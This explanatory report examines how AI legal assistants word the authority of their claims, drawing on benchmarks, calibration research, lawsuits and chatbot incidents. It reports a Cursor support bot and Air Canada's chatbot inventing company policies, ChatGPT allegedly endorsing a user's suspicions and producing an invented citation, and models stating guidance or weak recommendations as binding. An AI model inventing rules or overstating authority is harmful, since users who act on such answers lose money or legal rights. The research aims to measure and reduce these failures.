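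The models rarely abstained when they could not answer correctly. Chen and colleagues calculated how often answers that scored 40 or less on three such tasks named a specific case or citation instead of abstaining. This Misleading Answer Rate exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models. Telling a model to express uncertainty reduced invented citations but did not produce more correct ones.

These scores should be read with caution, because a real and relevant case counted as a miss if the court hadn't cited it, and because newer models have replaced many of those tested. The models did far better at checking a citation they were given, scoring from 40 to 96, which is a reason to prefer assistants that look up a source and then check it over those that cite from memory. But none of the benchmark's five tasks tests whether a model can tell if a case is binding on a particular court, so a model could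 excel at all of them and still present a non-binding precedent as binding.

Without a citation, a user can't check what an assistant tells her about a claim's status. If the owner opens the link for the ban on demonstrations, she lands on the Department's list of answers and can scroll down to the notice that the list isn't binding. But she has to click the link and know why the notice matters. A stricter citation checker could do part of this work for her by testing the claim's full warrant, including whether the source is current and has the stated status.

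### Confidence levels

An owner thinking of asking for a demonstration mostly wants to know what will happen if she asks. Holmes, the judge who described the "bad man", thought this was all lawyers could usefully tell anyone. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On his account, a legal duty is just a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for acting in a certain way.

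Followers of Holmes can say that a good forecast already reflects the legal status of each source. An owner who demands papers will almost certainly lose if the customer complains, because a binding regulation forbids it. An owner who asks for a demonstration will probably lose, because a court may respect the Department's view. An owner who puts up no welcome sign faces no legal risk. A lawyer who gives these three probabilities has told the owner everything about the sources that affects her, in a form she can use.

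The owner can't tell from a single probability what to do next. If she has a 70% chance of losing because the facts are in doubt, she should find out more about the dog, but if the doubt comes from relying on guidance alone, she needs a lawyer's opinion of the guidance. Hart raised the deeper objection that a judge who asks what the law requires can't find the answer by predicting her own ruling.

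AI researchers study whether a model's wording matches how sure the model is, regardless of what a court might do. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that models may never have the information to separate all their correct answers from their errors, but can still tell users when they are unsure. They compare this to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a diagnosis from a hypothesis, not for knowing everything. In their scheme, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well contradict itself.

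This match between wording and confidence is faithful calibration. Researchers score an answer with the formula

F = 1 − (1/L) Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)|

where L is the number of sentences, dec(s) is how decisive sentence s sounds and conf(s) is how confident the model is in it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over all the sentences. To measure decisiveness, a second model rates the wording using examples based on how people interpret hedges. To measure confidence, researchers put the same question to the model again, perhaps ten times, and count how many of the new answers contradict the sentence. If one in ten does, the confidence is 0.9.

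Here is the calculation for three sentences, with invented ratings:

| Sentence | dec(s) | conf(s) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can't require papers. | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| You can't make the dog demonstrate its task. | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| This dog probably isn't a service dog. | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The gaps add up to 0.4, so F = 1 − 0.4/3, or about 0.87. Softening the last sentence to "This dog may not be a service dog" might lower its decisiveness to 0.4 and close its gap, which would raise F to about 0.97.

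Averaging F over many answers can give a high score to a model that is usually confident but never expresses uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all in completely decisive language. If its confidence is 1.0 in 90 of them and 0.2 in the other ten, the average is 0.92, even though the wording of those ten doesn't reflect the model's low confidence. A measure called cMFG corrects for this by grouping answers by confidence and giving each group equal weight, which lowers the score in this example to (1.0 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6. If the model's confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always sounding certain would score 0.5 and always sounding half-sure would score 0.75, so even a score of 0.75 doesn't prove that the wording varies with the model's confidence.

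The results from 2026 are not encouraging. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied seven models in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, mostly ones that write out their reasoning before they answer. They scored each step of that reasoning with a variant of cMFG adapted to the range of confidence a model shows. When they measured confidence by repeated sampling, two of the reasoning models averaged 0.66 and 0.67 across five sets of problems, and scored 0.68 and 0.71 on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks.

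Those figures depend on how one measures confidence. When Gani and colleagues estimated it from the probabilities the models gave to each word, the same two models averaged 0.78 and 0.76. They warn against drawing conclusions from a single method. They also found that training a model to reason did not by itself improve the match, and that prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly did not help reasoning models.

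A model might still use hedges consistently, even if people would interpret them differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, such as "I think", they calculated the model's average confidence when it used that phrase. That average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 within the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one. The models also used different hedges at similar levels of confidence. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges at all, but not much from whether it writes "perhaps" or "likely".

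Even perfect faithful calibration would not show a claim's status, because a model can be certain of a claim that isn't binding. If it gives the same answer about demonstrations all ten times, its confidence is 1.0. Both "You can't make the dog demonstrate its task" and "The Justice Department's nonbinding guidance says not to make the dog demonstrate its task" then earn a perfect score, so training a model to raise that score would not favor the sentence that mentions the guidance.

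The best answer to this is that a claim's status is itself a fact, so a model can be more or less sure of it. It could write, "This is almost certainly guidance and not a regulation," and the formula would apply to that sentence too. This works only if the model states the status. Faithful calibration can then show how far to trust that statement, which is useful when an assistant has retrieved a paragraph without its heading.

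### Withheld advice

Many lawyers would rather the assistant stopped before reaching a conclusion about the owner's case. Besides the risk of error, they object that a chatbot may not ask questions until the important facts are clear, keep the conversation confidential or answer for bad advice, as a lawyer does.

For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held seven online workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, including practising lawyers, law teachers and students. The researchers collected 33 realistic questions, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice, and showed each group 20 of them with seven possible kinds of response. These ranged from a warning or refusal, to legal information and help thinking the problem over, to a recommended course of action. Each expert chose a few questions, picked or wrote a suitable response to each, and then discussed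 the choices with the others.

Most of the experts favoured the middle of the range. Nobody chose a bare content warning, and few wanted the assistant to recommend actions. Experts who used AI more often were more open to tailored answers. The sample was small and almost entirely American, and the participants were judging 2023 models, so the votes are a poor guide to what lawyers think now. Their reasons are still more useful than the votes. One participant, for example, worried that "so many facts are missing" from a user's story.

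The experts were mostly comfortable with an assistant giving legal information but not a legal opinion. They did not want it to judge the legal consequences of a user's case, recommend actions, predict who would win, or weigh the pros and cons of an action. For example, it may state that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington State, but saying whether someone commits that offence by falling asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking would be a legal opinion.

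Cheong and colleagues explain the line with IRAC (issue, rule, analysis, conclusion), a method law students learn for analysing a problem. An assistant that followed the experts' advice would identify the restaurant owner's *issue*, whether this dog is a service animal, and quote the *rule* that a service animal must be trained to do something that helps with a disability. It would leave the *analysis* of what the customer said and the *conclusion* to her.

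Withholding advice keeps the assistant's own inference apart from the law, which is often the most valuable distinction. But it doesn't separate the sources of law and guidance. The regulation and the Department's answers both count as legal information, so an assistant could give only legal information and still present guidance as a binding rule. The assistant also can't avoid all inference, because it has to choose which rule to quote. When it picks the ADA over the law that governs airlines, it has already applied the law to the fact that the owner runs a restaurant.

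Withholding advice can also leave users without information they need. The café owner who asked about the $10 pet charge would have to work out for herself that a ban on surcharges covers her surcharge. Yona and colleagues simulate a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and is only moderately good at identifying which ones. To cut its errors to 5% by refusing to answer, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

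The experts would reply that an assistant can help without giving an opinion. Many of them liked the idea of a chatbot that asks follow-up questions, as lawyers do at a first meeting. Asking "What has the dog been trained to do?" would help the owner more than guessing or recommending a lawyer. But one participant worried that when a chatbot narrows down the facts, "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer."

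### The law on chatbots and legal advice

The line between information and advice comes from laws against practising law without a licence, and courts have drawn it in different places. Cheong and colleagues cite a 1966 decision against Norman Dacey, a Connecticut financial adviser who was not a lawyer. The court held that his booklet on trusts and taxes was unauthorised legal advice. A year later, New York's highest court allowed the sale of Dacey's book *How to Avoid Probate!* because a book for the general public doesn't advise a particular person about a particular situation. By that test, an assistant looks more like an adviser when it applies a regulation to a user's situation than when it only repeats the regulation.

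A lawsuit pending before a federal court in Illinois in October 2026 may show how these laws apply to AI. Kalish (2026) describes the dispute in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening the case. The insurer alleges that she uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and that ChatGPT agreed. She then dismissed her lawyers and, according to the insurer, used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, including one with an invented citation.

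Nippon Life's *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and that it can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract or assist an abuse of process. Kalish thinks the licensing claim would be easy to decide if an unlicensed friend had given the same help, since Illinois exempts people who represent themselves but not those who assist them. The claim is harder to decide against a company, because Nippon Life relied on a statute from the 1800s about unlicensed individuals rather than a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services.

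If the allegations are true, Dela Torre also misjudged the status of what she read. The release was binding, and ChatGPT's agreement with her was at most its own inference. ChatGPT might have prevented the dispute by telling her so, or by refusing to discuss her lawyer's advice. OpenAI's terms already give some support for refusing. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* quotes a version from October 2025 that restricts tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

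Most of the newer state laws on chatbots and licensed professions concern mental health. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026) gives examples from Nevada, Utah and Illinois. Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 1, 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has instead used consumer protection law. In 2025 it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", over claims that its service could match a human lawyer. These measures address what a chatbot or its maker claims to be, but not how the chatbot should phrase a statement about the law.

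A New York bill, S7263, would go further. The law firm Dechert explains that it would bar chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws forbid an unlicensed person to give. Users could sue for damages, and Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes that a company couldn't escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and was still there in early September.

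The bill's sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that a person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice faces criminal liability, so there should also be consequences when a chatbot invents a medical licence. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that concern but objects that the bill reaches far beyond impersonation and makes courts guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The bar association's committee supports the bill, whose current text also covers land surveying and interior design, but wants lawmakers to proceed one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake.

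An unlicensed friend may normally tell the restaurant owner what paragraph (c)(6) says, so an assistant probably could too under this bill. Giving her its own conclusion about her customer's dog would be riskier, and labelling that conclusion as an inference would not necessarily make it lawful.

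## Marking the status of each consequential claim

The restaurant owner may get a plain answer, a citation, a confidence level or a refusal and still be unable to tell the regulation from the Justice Department's interpretation of it. Another view is that an assistant should track the status of every claim that matters to the user. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Researchers usually define a legal hallucination as a false statement or an invented citation, but Taranukhin and Shwartz define it as a legal claim without *warrant*, meaning that no authority justifies the claim as the assistant stated it.

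### Claim, authority and context

Warrant is a relation, W(c, a, k), between a claim c, an authority a and a context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case and the kind of user. The relation holds if the authority meets five conditions:

1. It exists.
2. It applies in the relevant jurisdiction.
3. It is current on the date in question.
4. It has the legal status that the answer gives it.
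5. It supports the claim.

Suppose an assistant tells the restaurant owner that staff may not make the dog demonstrate its task, and cites the Justice Department's published answers. That document exists, is current, covers US restaurants and contains the statement. The claim has warrant if the assistant writes "the Department's guidance says", but fails the fourth condition if it writes "federal law forbids". Both versions cite the same source, and a citation metric could pass either one.

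A claim can also lose its warrant when the context changes. An assistant had warrant to cite *Casey* as current law in 2021, but not after the Supreme Court overruled it.

Only consequential claims need this check, meaning those that could change what the user does, risks or believes she is owed. "You have 30 days to appeal" qualifies, while "deadlines vary, so check the local rules" usually doesn't. A definition counts when advice depends on it, but not when the user only wants to know what a word means. Calling a source binding, persuasive or overruled is normally a consequential claim too, so a reviewer would check a label such as "guidance" as well as the advice that follows it.

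### The 30-day answer

In the main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court entered judgment on May 1, 2026, and the user asks whether there are 30 days to appeal.

An assistant could answer yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit for appeals in civil cases. But the next paragraph, as set out in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026), gives every party 60 days if one of them is the United States, a federal agency or, in certain cases, a federal officer. The 30-day paragraph opens by mentioning this exception, but a model can easily omit it when summarising.

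Thirty days from May 1 ends on a Sunday, so the ordinary deadline would move to Monday, June 1. The actual deadline is June 30, 60 days from May 1. A user who believed the wrong answer and filed early would lose nothing, but one who asked on June 10 might abandon an appeal that was still open for almost three weeks. The 60-day deadline can also change, because a timely motion for a new trial, or certain other motions, restarts the filing period for all parties.

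The deadline also comes from a statute. In the findings of the *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011*, the US Congress traced both periods to section 2107 of title 28 as well as to Rule 4. The Supreme Court held in *Hamer v. Neighborhood Housing Services of Chicago* (2017) that a time limit for appealing from one federal court to another is jurisdictional only if it comes from a statute. Judges have no power to overlook a jurisdictional limit. An assistant that cited only the court rule would therefore name a binding authority but understate how strict the deadline is.

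### Support labels, responses and the warrant card

A reviewer who has matched a claim to a source gives the pair one of seven labels. Here they are with examples, mostly from the service-dog rules:

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the user's situation meets its conditions | "Restaurants may not require papers", citing paragraph (c)(6) |
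| Inferential support | The claim follows from the source by an explicit legal inference | "The café can't charge this customer the $10", citing paragraph (c)(8) |
| Partial support | The source supports a narrower claim or only part of it | "Staff may always ask what the dog does", citing paragraph (c)(6), which generally bars the question when the dog's job is obvious |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | "Staff may ask what her disability is", citing paragraph (c)(6) |
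| No address | The source is on the topic but doesn't deal with the claim | "Service dogs must wear vests", citing section 36.302(c) |
| Out of scope | The source doesn't govern the situation | "Restaurants may require papers", citing the rules for airlines |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none controls | "Judges must follow the Sentencing Commission's commentary", on which appeals courts disagree |

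The 30-day answer has partial support. Support labels don't identify every error of status, because a claim that presents guidance as law could still get the label "direct support" if it appears in the guidance. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore record status separately. Their main score counts a pair as warranted only if the support, the status and the fit with the context are all correct.

They also judge what the assistant does with the claim. It can answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn of a likely mistake, abstain, correct a false premise, or combine these. If a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, the assistant should say that she joined the majority. If a tenant without heating asks how long he has to sue but doesn't say where he lives, it should ask. Abstaining normally means withholding one unsupported conclusion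 and continuing the conversation. An assistant fails if it refuses everything when it could have given a narrower answer, or if it presents an unsafe, unsupported claim as settled.

A *warrant card* brings all this together in seven fields. A card for the mistaken answer could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal context | Federal civil case; judgment entered May 1, 2026; opponent is a federal agency; user is a member of the public |
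| Claim ledger | "You have 30 days to appeal" |
| Authority links | Rule 4(a)(1)(A) |
| Support label | Partial |
| Status metadata | Binding court rule, in force |
| Response policy | Narrow the claim by giving the 60-day exception; warn about motions that restart the clock |
| Risk note | High: the user may give up an appeal that is still open |

The status entry is correct, yet the answer is wrong. A label that said only "binding rule" would have made the mistake more convincing.

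A missed deadline is worse than a wrong date in a piece of background history, so one of the proposed scores weights errors by risk:

weighted error = Σ w(c) · 1[c fails] / Σ w(c)

The sums run over the consequential claims in an answer. The weight w(c) reflects how much harm an error in claim c could do, and 1[c fails] is 1 if the claim is unsupported, too broad or out of scope, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer makes three correct low-risk claims, each with a weight of 1, and gets a deadline wrong, with a weight of 5. The plain error rate is 25%, but the weighted error is 5/8, or 62.5%. If the deadline had a weight of 2, the weighted error would be 40%, so the result depends heavily on the chosen weights. Taranukhin and Shwartz want designers to fix the weights in advance and report how the results change with other values.

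### A pilot without a deployed model

To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and three answers to each. For each prompt, one answer stated a default rule and cited a real, relevant source, one was a broad refusal, and one was meant to be warranted. The 18 answers contained 42 claim-authority pairs.

All 18 responses passed the checks that their sources existed and were relevant. Only seven passed on response policy: the six written to be warranted and the 30-day answer to a user whose opponent was a private company. The other five default answers failed on both warrant and response policy. All six refusals passed on warrant, because their few claims were true, but failed on response policy. A benchmark that scored only warrant would therefore reward an assistant for saying almost nothing.

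These results show that the labels can diverge, but the researchers wrote the answers to illustrate these patterns. The pilot tested no deployed model, so it can't show how often assistants make such errors, as Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge. It also doesn't show whether independent reviewers would assign the same labels. The researchers propose testing several public systems on 20 to 50 prompts with two reviewers. They add that their programme would be less urgent if warrant records rarely changed the diagnosis of high-risk errors.

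There is some evidence from real systems that checking only the final answer misses many errors. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 legal agents, models that search and reason in several steps, on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. It covered 27 types of error, including "hierarchy error", or confusing the rank of sources. On the questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the correct responses still contained at least one substantive legal error in the steps behind them. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because the researchers kept only those fixed-answer questions that six other models had failed on every attempt. An AI judge marked the responses, and the test didn't cover the difference between binding and persuasive precedent.

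### Two invented company policies

Two companies' support chatbots have told customers about rules that the companies never made.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt looked for a bereavement fare on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

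In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated an inaccurate answer from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, a customer, a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

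Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was on its site. The tribunal replied that the airline hadn't explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms failed because it described the terms without producing them. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

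The tribunal compensated one Air Canada customer for a misleading statement. It didn't hold that the 90-day rule had become the airline's policy, so other passengers gained no right to apply after their trips. A small-claims ruling like this doesn't bind the courts, so an assistant should cite it as an example, not as settled law. The airline gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used, so it may not have been a language model. The case still shows that checking whether a citation is real and relevant isn't enough, because the chatbot linked to a real, relevant page that contradicted its answer.

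The second incident concerned Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool. In April 2025 some users found that switching between computers logged them out. One wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam", an AI system, saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (Fisher, 2025, *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*). The policy didn't exist. Users announced on Reddit that they were cancelling, and the company took about three hours to correct the claim there. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes the complaints about transparency that followed.

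Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, who wrote, "We have no such policy", and blamed an incorrect response from a "front-line AI support bot". He later said that the company had refunded the user who raised the issue and now labelled AI replies to support emails. The logouts appear to have come from a fault that affected slow connections.

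The support bot turned a guess about why something was happening into a rule about what customers were allowed to do. Cursor's new label shows customers who wrote a reply, but not whether the reply describes a real policy, so a labelled email could still contain the same invented rule. If the bot had checked each claim, it would have found no authority for this one. It could then have written, "I can't find any rule that limits you to one device, so this may be a fault."

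### Contested law, cost, clutter and false authority

Lawyers often disagree about what the law is. *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* argues that many legal tasks have no single accepted answer to compare a model's output with, so measuring hallucinations reliably is impossible in practice. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that reviewers should record the disagreement as "unsettled", and that an assistant should get credit for reporting a conflict and lose marks for hiding one.

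That reply depends on reviewers being able to agree on which questions are unsettled, and the evidence that they can is mixed. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), two legally trained reviewers judged whether passages from French court decisions applied particular articles of the Civil Code without naming them. They agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 pairs of passage and article, when chance would have produced about 50%. Two thirds of the best system's false positives were in the third of pairs on which the reviewers disagreed. But the researchers had selected those 1,015 pairs to be difficult. In a control sample of 100 pairs that an AI filter had rejected, the reviewers agreed on 98.

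Other legal benchmarks have similar trouble. Experts who rated compliance with the EU's AI Act for *AIReg-Bench* (2025) agreed only moderately. *Validate Your Authority* (2026), which concerns how later cases treat earlier ones, marks a model wrong for choosing "criticized by" when the reference label is "disagreed with by". Dividing answers into separate points before review may help. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports that this raised agreement about correctness by 11%, though agreement about relevance stayed low. Reviewers will probably find it easier to agree on who issued a document, and when, than on what it implies. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want benchmarks to report agreement separately for each dimension.

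A first benchmark would need an estimated 250 prompts with three answers each, yielding 1,500 to 3,000 claim-authority pairs. Drafting the labels would take 10 to 20 minutes per prompt, and legal review another 20 to 40 for difficult ones. The total would be 125 to 250 expert hours plus setup, or about five minutes per pair. A research group could manage that, but the figures come from the small pilot with its short, hand-written answers, and real answers may take longer. Every legal system also needs its own categories of status. If the benchmark stores each source as it stood on a given date, its items can still test questions about that date after the law changes.

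The obvious practical complaint is that the fields would clutter the answer. With six consequential claims and seven fields for each, the restaurant owner would have 42 entries to read at the door. Taranukhin and Shwartz would show the full card to a lawyer and translate it into plain language for the public. They would also use lighter records for translation or explaining vocabulary. This answers the complaint about length, but someone still has to decide what to leave out of the plain version, and simplified answers easily lose exceptions, as has already happened with government chatbots.

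The risk that a label makes a wrong claim more believable is harder to address. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) took "high confidence" to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that readers were slightly less confident about fallacious comments when no source was shown. They were not significantly less confident when a label identified the writer as human, AI or both, but the comparison between those groups was inconclusive. Users could check the source behind a label, but most probably won't. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) recorded citation checks in only 9.77% of cases.

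*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) specifies labels for AI output but states that they don't establish that a source supports a claim or that the claim is correct. If the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested had labelled the status of each step in their reasoning, many of the labels would have been attached to legal errors. An assistant should therefore use the label "binding rule" only after checking the source.

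### One answer in three formats

An assistant that has worked out the status of its claims can show it with explicit tags, in grouped sections or through ordinary wording. Here is an answer with tags for the user who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs:

> BINDING RULE (Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(B)): When a federal agency is a party, the deadline to appeal is 60 days after entry of judgment. BINDING RULE (Rule 4(a)(4)): Some motions, such as one for a new trial, restart the 60-day period. MY INFERENCE: The Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency, so your deadline is June 30, 2026, unless someone has filed such a motion. COMMON PRACTICE: Lawyers usually file before the last day.

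The same claims in grouped sections:

> Two binding rules apply. When a federal agency is a party, the deadline to appeal is 60 days after entry of judgment (Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(B)), and some motions, such as one for a new trial, restart that period (Rule 4(a)(4)). I infer that your deadline is June 30, 2026, unless someone has filed such a motion, because the Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency. As a matter of common practice, lawyers usually file before the last day.

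And in ordinary wording:

> You have until June 30, 2026, unless someone has filed a motion that restarts the filing period, such as one for a new trial. I calculated that date from Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(B), which sets a deadline of 60 days after entry of judgment when a federal agency, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, is a party. Lawyers usually file before the last day, though no rule requires it.

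The three versions are about the same length, so length matters little in choosing between them. Tags are the easiest for software to check, and the user can copy a sentence and its tag together. But tags interrupt the answer, and the user has to know what "binding" covers. In the tagged version, the date she asked for also comes near the end.

Grouped sections are easy to scan and keep the assistant's conclusions separate from the law. They suit longer answers with several rules and several conclusions. In a short answer, the user has to connect a conclusion under one heading to its premises under another. A bullet copied into an email also loses its heading, as extracts from ISO standards do.

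With ordinary wording, the assistant can begin with the date, and readers don't need a key. Courts already write this way for people without lawyers. The US District Court for the Eastern District of New York (2011) tells litigants in a single sentence that Rule 4(a)(1) requires them to file within 30 days, or 60 if the United States or one of its officers or agencies is a party. The sentence names the rule and puts the exception next to the default, which the mistaken 30-day answer did not do.

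Prose can also hide a missing source. The third version gives no source for the statement that a motion restarts the clock, and most readers wouldn't notice, but a missing tag would stand out. An assistant could avoid this by keeping the tagged version as its working record and writing the prose from it. The user would read the date first, and her lawyer could open the record to find Rule 4(a)(4).

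## Do models preserve status in their wording?

Researchers have just begun to measure whether an assistant's wording gives each claim the right amount of authority. Most tests of legal and medical AI check only whether an answer is correct.

### How to score it

A direct test has four steps. The researcher splits each answer into separate claims and keeps the consequential ones. Someone who knows the field then traces each claim to its source and records its true status. Next, judges read the answer and mark the status that the wording of each claim conveys. They should not see the true status, because they might read it into the wording. Finally, the researcher tabulates the conveyed status against the true status. The judges record only how a claim sounds, unlike Taranukhin and Shwartz's support labels, which record whether a source backs it.

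Suppose two models each make 100 claims, of which 40 are binding rules and 20 belong to each of the other kinds. These invented results are for model A:

| True status | Worded as binding rule | Worded as official interpretation | Worded as common practice | Worded as own inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule (40) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Official interpretation (20) | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Common practice (20) | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
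| Own inference (20) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

And these are for model B:

| True status | Worded as binding rule | Worded as official interpretation | Worded as common practice | Worded as own inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule (40) | 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Official interpretation (20) | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Common practice (20) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Own inference (20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The correct claims are on the diagonal. Both models get 80 of 100 right, but model A's errors all overstate a claim's status, while model B's all understate it. Model A words 60 claims as binding, and 20 of those are not. Every claim that model B words as binding is binding, but it presents half of the 40 binding rules as something weaker. For example, a restaurant owner might read in model A's answer that service dogs must wear vests, when no rule requires it, and in model B's that restaurants don't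 usually ask for papers, when a rule forbids them to ask.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, which matters because some errors do more harm than others. If an understated binding rule does three times as much harm as an overstated claim, model A's errors add up to 20 and model B's to 60. Errors in the same direction can also differ in harm. The owner loses almost nothing by obeying the Justice Department's view on demonstrations as if it were law, but she may break the law by turning away a dog without a vest. The weights therefore have to reflect the risk of each claim, as in Taranukhin and Shwartz's weighted error, as well as the direction of the error.

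*Validate Your Authority* is a published example of weighting some errors more heavily than others. It used 239 real citations, and models had to label how a later court treated an earlier case. Each label has a severity from 1 (a neutral mention) to 5 (the earlier case is no longer good law). The Average Severity Error is the average difference in severity between the model's label and the correct one. Confusing "criticized" with "limited" counts as an error of one point, while calling an invalidated case neutral counts as four. On the more detailed set of labels, GPT-5-mini was right more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (67.7% against 64.6%), but Gemini had a lower Average Severity Error (0.38 against 0.43) because its mistakes were milder.

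That scale penalizes errors in either direction equally. A lawyer who wrongly believes that a case is no longer good law gives up a usable argument, but the opposite mistake may lead the lawyer to cite an invalid case to a judge. A score for authority status would need to treat those errors differently.

Nobody appears to have published a full table of this kind for a deployed assistant. Existing studies each cover part of it, and many test whether a model can identify a claim's status, not how it words the claim.

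### Weak medical recommendations that sound strong

The closest published test comes from medicine, where guideline panels label their recommendations strong or weak. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) took all 59 statements from four colorectal guidelines of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy and wrote a short patient case for each. In December 2025, they asked GPT-5.2 once per case, through OpenAI's ordinary web interface, what current guidelines recommended.

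Three specialists marked each answer pass or fail on content and on wording, and the majority decided each mark. An answer passed on content if it agreed with the guideline, and on wording if its tone fitted the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. For example, an answer that used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation failed on wording.

| Statements | Number | Content matched | Wording matched |
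|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 54 (91.5%) | 44 (74.6%) |
| Strong recommendations | 44 | 40 (90.9%) | 38 (86.4%) |
| Weak recommendations | 15 | 14 (93.3%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence | 41 | 38 (92.7%) | 37 (90.2%) |
| Low-quality evidence | 18 | 16 (88.9%) | 8 (44.4%) |
| All, with a prompt about wording | 59 | 57 (96.6%) | 56 (94.9%) |

GPT-5.2 got the content of weak recommendations right as often as that of strong ones, but it usually worded the weak ones too firmly. On these counts, at least nine of its 15 answers about weak recommendations gave the right advice with overly firm wording, and would have passed a benchmark that checked only the advice.

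The last row comes from a second round, in which the researchers told GPT-5.2 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence and to "calibrate the wording". Twelve more answers passed on wording than in the first round. If the specialists also marked down strong recommendations that sounded weak, the model can't have achieved this just by softening everything. Most doctors and patients don't write such prompts, so the first round is a better guide to what they would see.

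The study has several weaknesses. The three specialists who judged the wording also wrote the paper, and they knew the true strength of each recommendation. They agreed almost perfectly (a chance-corrected kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but people who share the same knowledge can also share a bias. The study used only one answer per case, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers asked again. The wording mark combines strength and evidence, so it doesn't show which of the two an answer misrepresented.

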